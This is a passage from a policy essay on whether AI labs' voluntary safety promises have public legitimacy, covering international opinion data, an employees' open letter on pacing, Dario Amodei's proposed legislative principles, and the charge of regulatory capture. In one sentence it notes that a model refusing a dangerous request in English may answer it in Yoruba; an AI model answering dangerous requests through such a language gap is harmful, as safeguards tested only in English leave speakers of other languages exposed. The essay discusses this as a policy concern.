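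The argument that labs' safety promises benefit people in other countries is strongest for stolen models and catastrophic misuse, and weaker where harm depends on language or local politics. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Yoruba, so a promise to test models in English does less for Nigerians than for Americans. People can also welcome a safeguard but want a say in how strict it is. The benefits of safety give other countries a good reason to want labs to keep their promises, but they don't show that the public in those countries has agreed to let labs set the rules.

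Opinion data fit the idea that people want some say over foreign labs. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, majorities of 60% to 86% in all 47 countries wanted international law on AI. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international rules to national ones, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese people preferred national rules. The US and China have most of the frontier labs, and their governments can already give those labs orders. Lundgren and Tallberg offer a different explanation, that people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position, as they do in trade.

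### Calls for law from inside the companies

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools could make an agreement possible if labs will slow down only when they can check that their rivals are doing the same.

The signatories know the technology well and asked for something that could slow their own employers. But they chose to sign, so they may not represent their colleagues, and many AI employees own shares in their companies. The letter asked for government help with pacing, which need not mean a statute. It is better evidence that many insiders doubt companies can manage the pace alone than that they agree on a law.

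Company leaders went further on 30 November. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed five principles for legislation on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) adds that, under his proposal, labs would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's.

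Amodei still believes in voluntary action, though he thinks only law can make every company comply. He argues that a lab with good safety practices attracts staff, which pressures other labs to copy it, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

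His main evidence for the race to the top is his own experience with recruiting, and several labs, including Anthropic, have since weakened their promises to pause. His argument for law is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions. One careless lab could cause serious harm even if every other lab kept its promises.

Amodei's plan also uses promises as trials for future law. Anthropic first committed to embedded evaluators and has begun working with them, and Amodei says the White House accord then encouraged similar steps across the industry. He now wants legislation to require them. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported that the accord's framework could later become law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding.

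So far, the trial hasn't led to a law. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's September warnings met political resistance in Washington. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the accord as "police yourselves". VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject.

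A company risks little by asking for a law when Congress isn't about to pass one. The request is more convincing if the company accepts some of the burden beforehand, and Amodei says Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks and pushed back its releases. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he has also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, so even people who trust him have reason to think company promises aren't enough.

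### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control. Sacks argues that big labs can afford the fixed costs of compliance, especially if each sells a single family of models, while the many businesses that build small custom models can't.

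If the rules apply to everyone, compliance can take a much larger share of a small company's revenue than a large one's. Suppose it costs $10 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a lab that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. A law can exempt small developers, though, as California's SB 53 does by applying its main duties to large frontier labs. Amodei describes his proposal as *frontier* legislation, which suggests that it would not cover most small custom models.

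VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter, so exempting these models has a drawback. But the more of them a law covers, the stronger Sacks's objection becomes.

Limits on the speed of AI development could also protect the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic would keep its lead if every lab had to slow down equally, but if the limits applied only to the most capable models, its rivals could catch up and it would lose more than most. Whether the plan favours Anthropic therefore depends on details Congress would have to settle.

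AI companies don't always act as if regulation helps them. They lobbied heavily against California's SB 1047, which was aimed at the largest models and would have left most start-ups alone. Some may now want law so that they can predict what the government will do, rather than to shut out competitors. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, reports that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden proposed.

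Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks had earlier suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation in September, which set off much of the debate, was "orchestrated". Even if it was, it can't have been the source of the concern inside the companies, because the employees' letter had appeared more than a month before.

A proposal can be good even if it serves the company making it, and most Americans want more regulation whether or not Anthropic would benefit. The charge that AI labs shape regulation to their own advantage is a good reason for someone else to decide which companies a law covers and what it costs them, but a weaker reason to rely on voluntary promises, which the labs also write.

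### Accepted promises and good promises

People may accept a promise that a company later breaks. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause, then dropped that promise in 2026. Anyone who was reassured by it wasn't foolish to believe it, but their trust didn't stop the company from dropping it.

Companies can also keep promises that the public doubts. Only about a third of Americans told Edelman in 2024 that they trusted AI companies, yet Wang and colleagues found public evidence that OpenAI had met 83% of the indicators they used to assess its White House commitments. Some doubters may have been judging OpenAI by its competitors, or by what social media companies had done years earlier. They may also have thought that the commitments asked for too little, and a high score for keeping them wouldn't change that view.

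Malhotra and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat public acceptance as a sign of quality. If a shallow promise by a whole industry can win most of the acceptance that a deep one would, people may accept an arrangement because of who signed it and hardly notice what it requires. Whether it deserves acceptance depends on factors such as what the company has to do, who checks, and whether the people at risk can object.

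Americans who accept the White House accord and those who distrust it will both have little evidence about whether it works unless the companies choose to publish what their auditors find.
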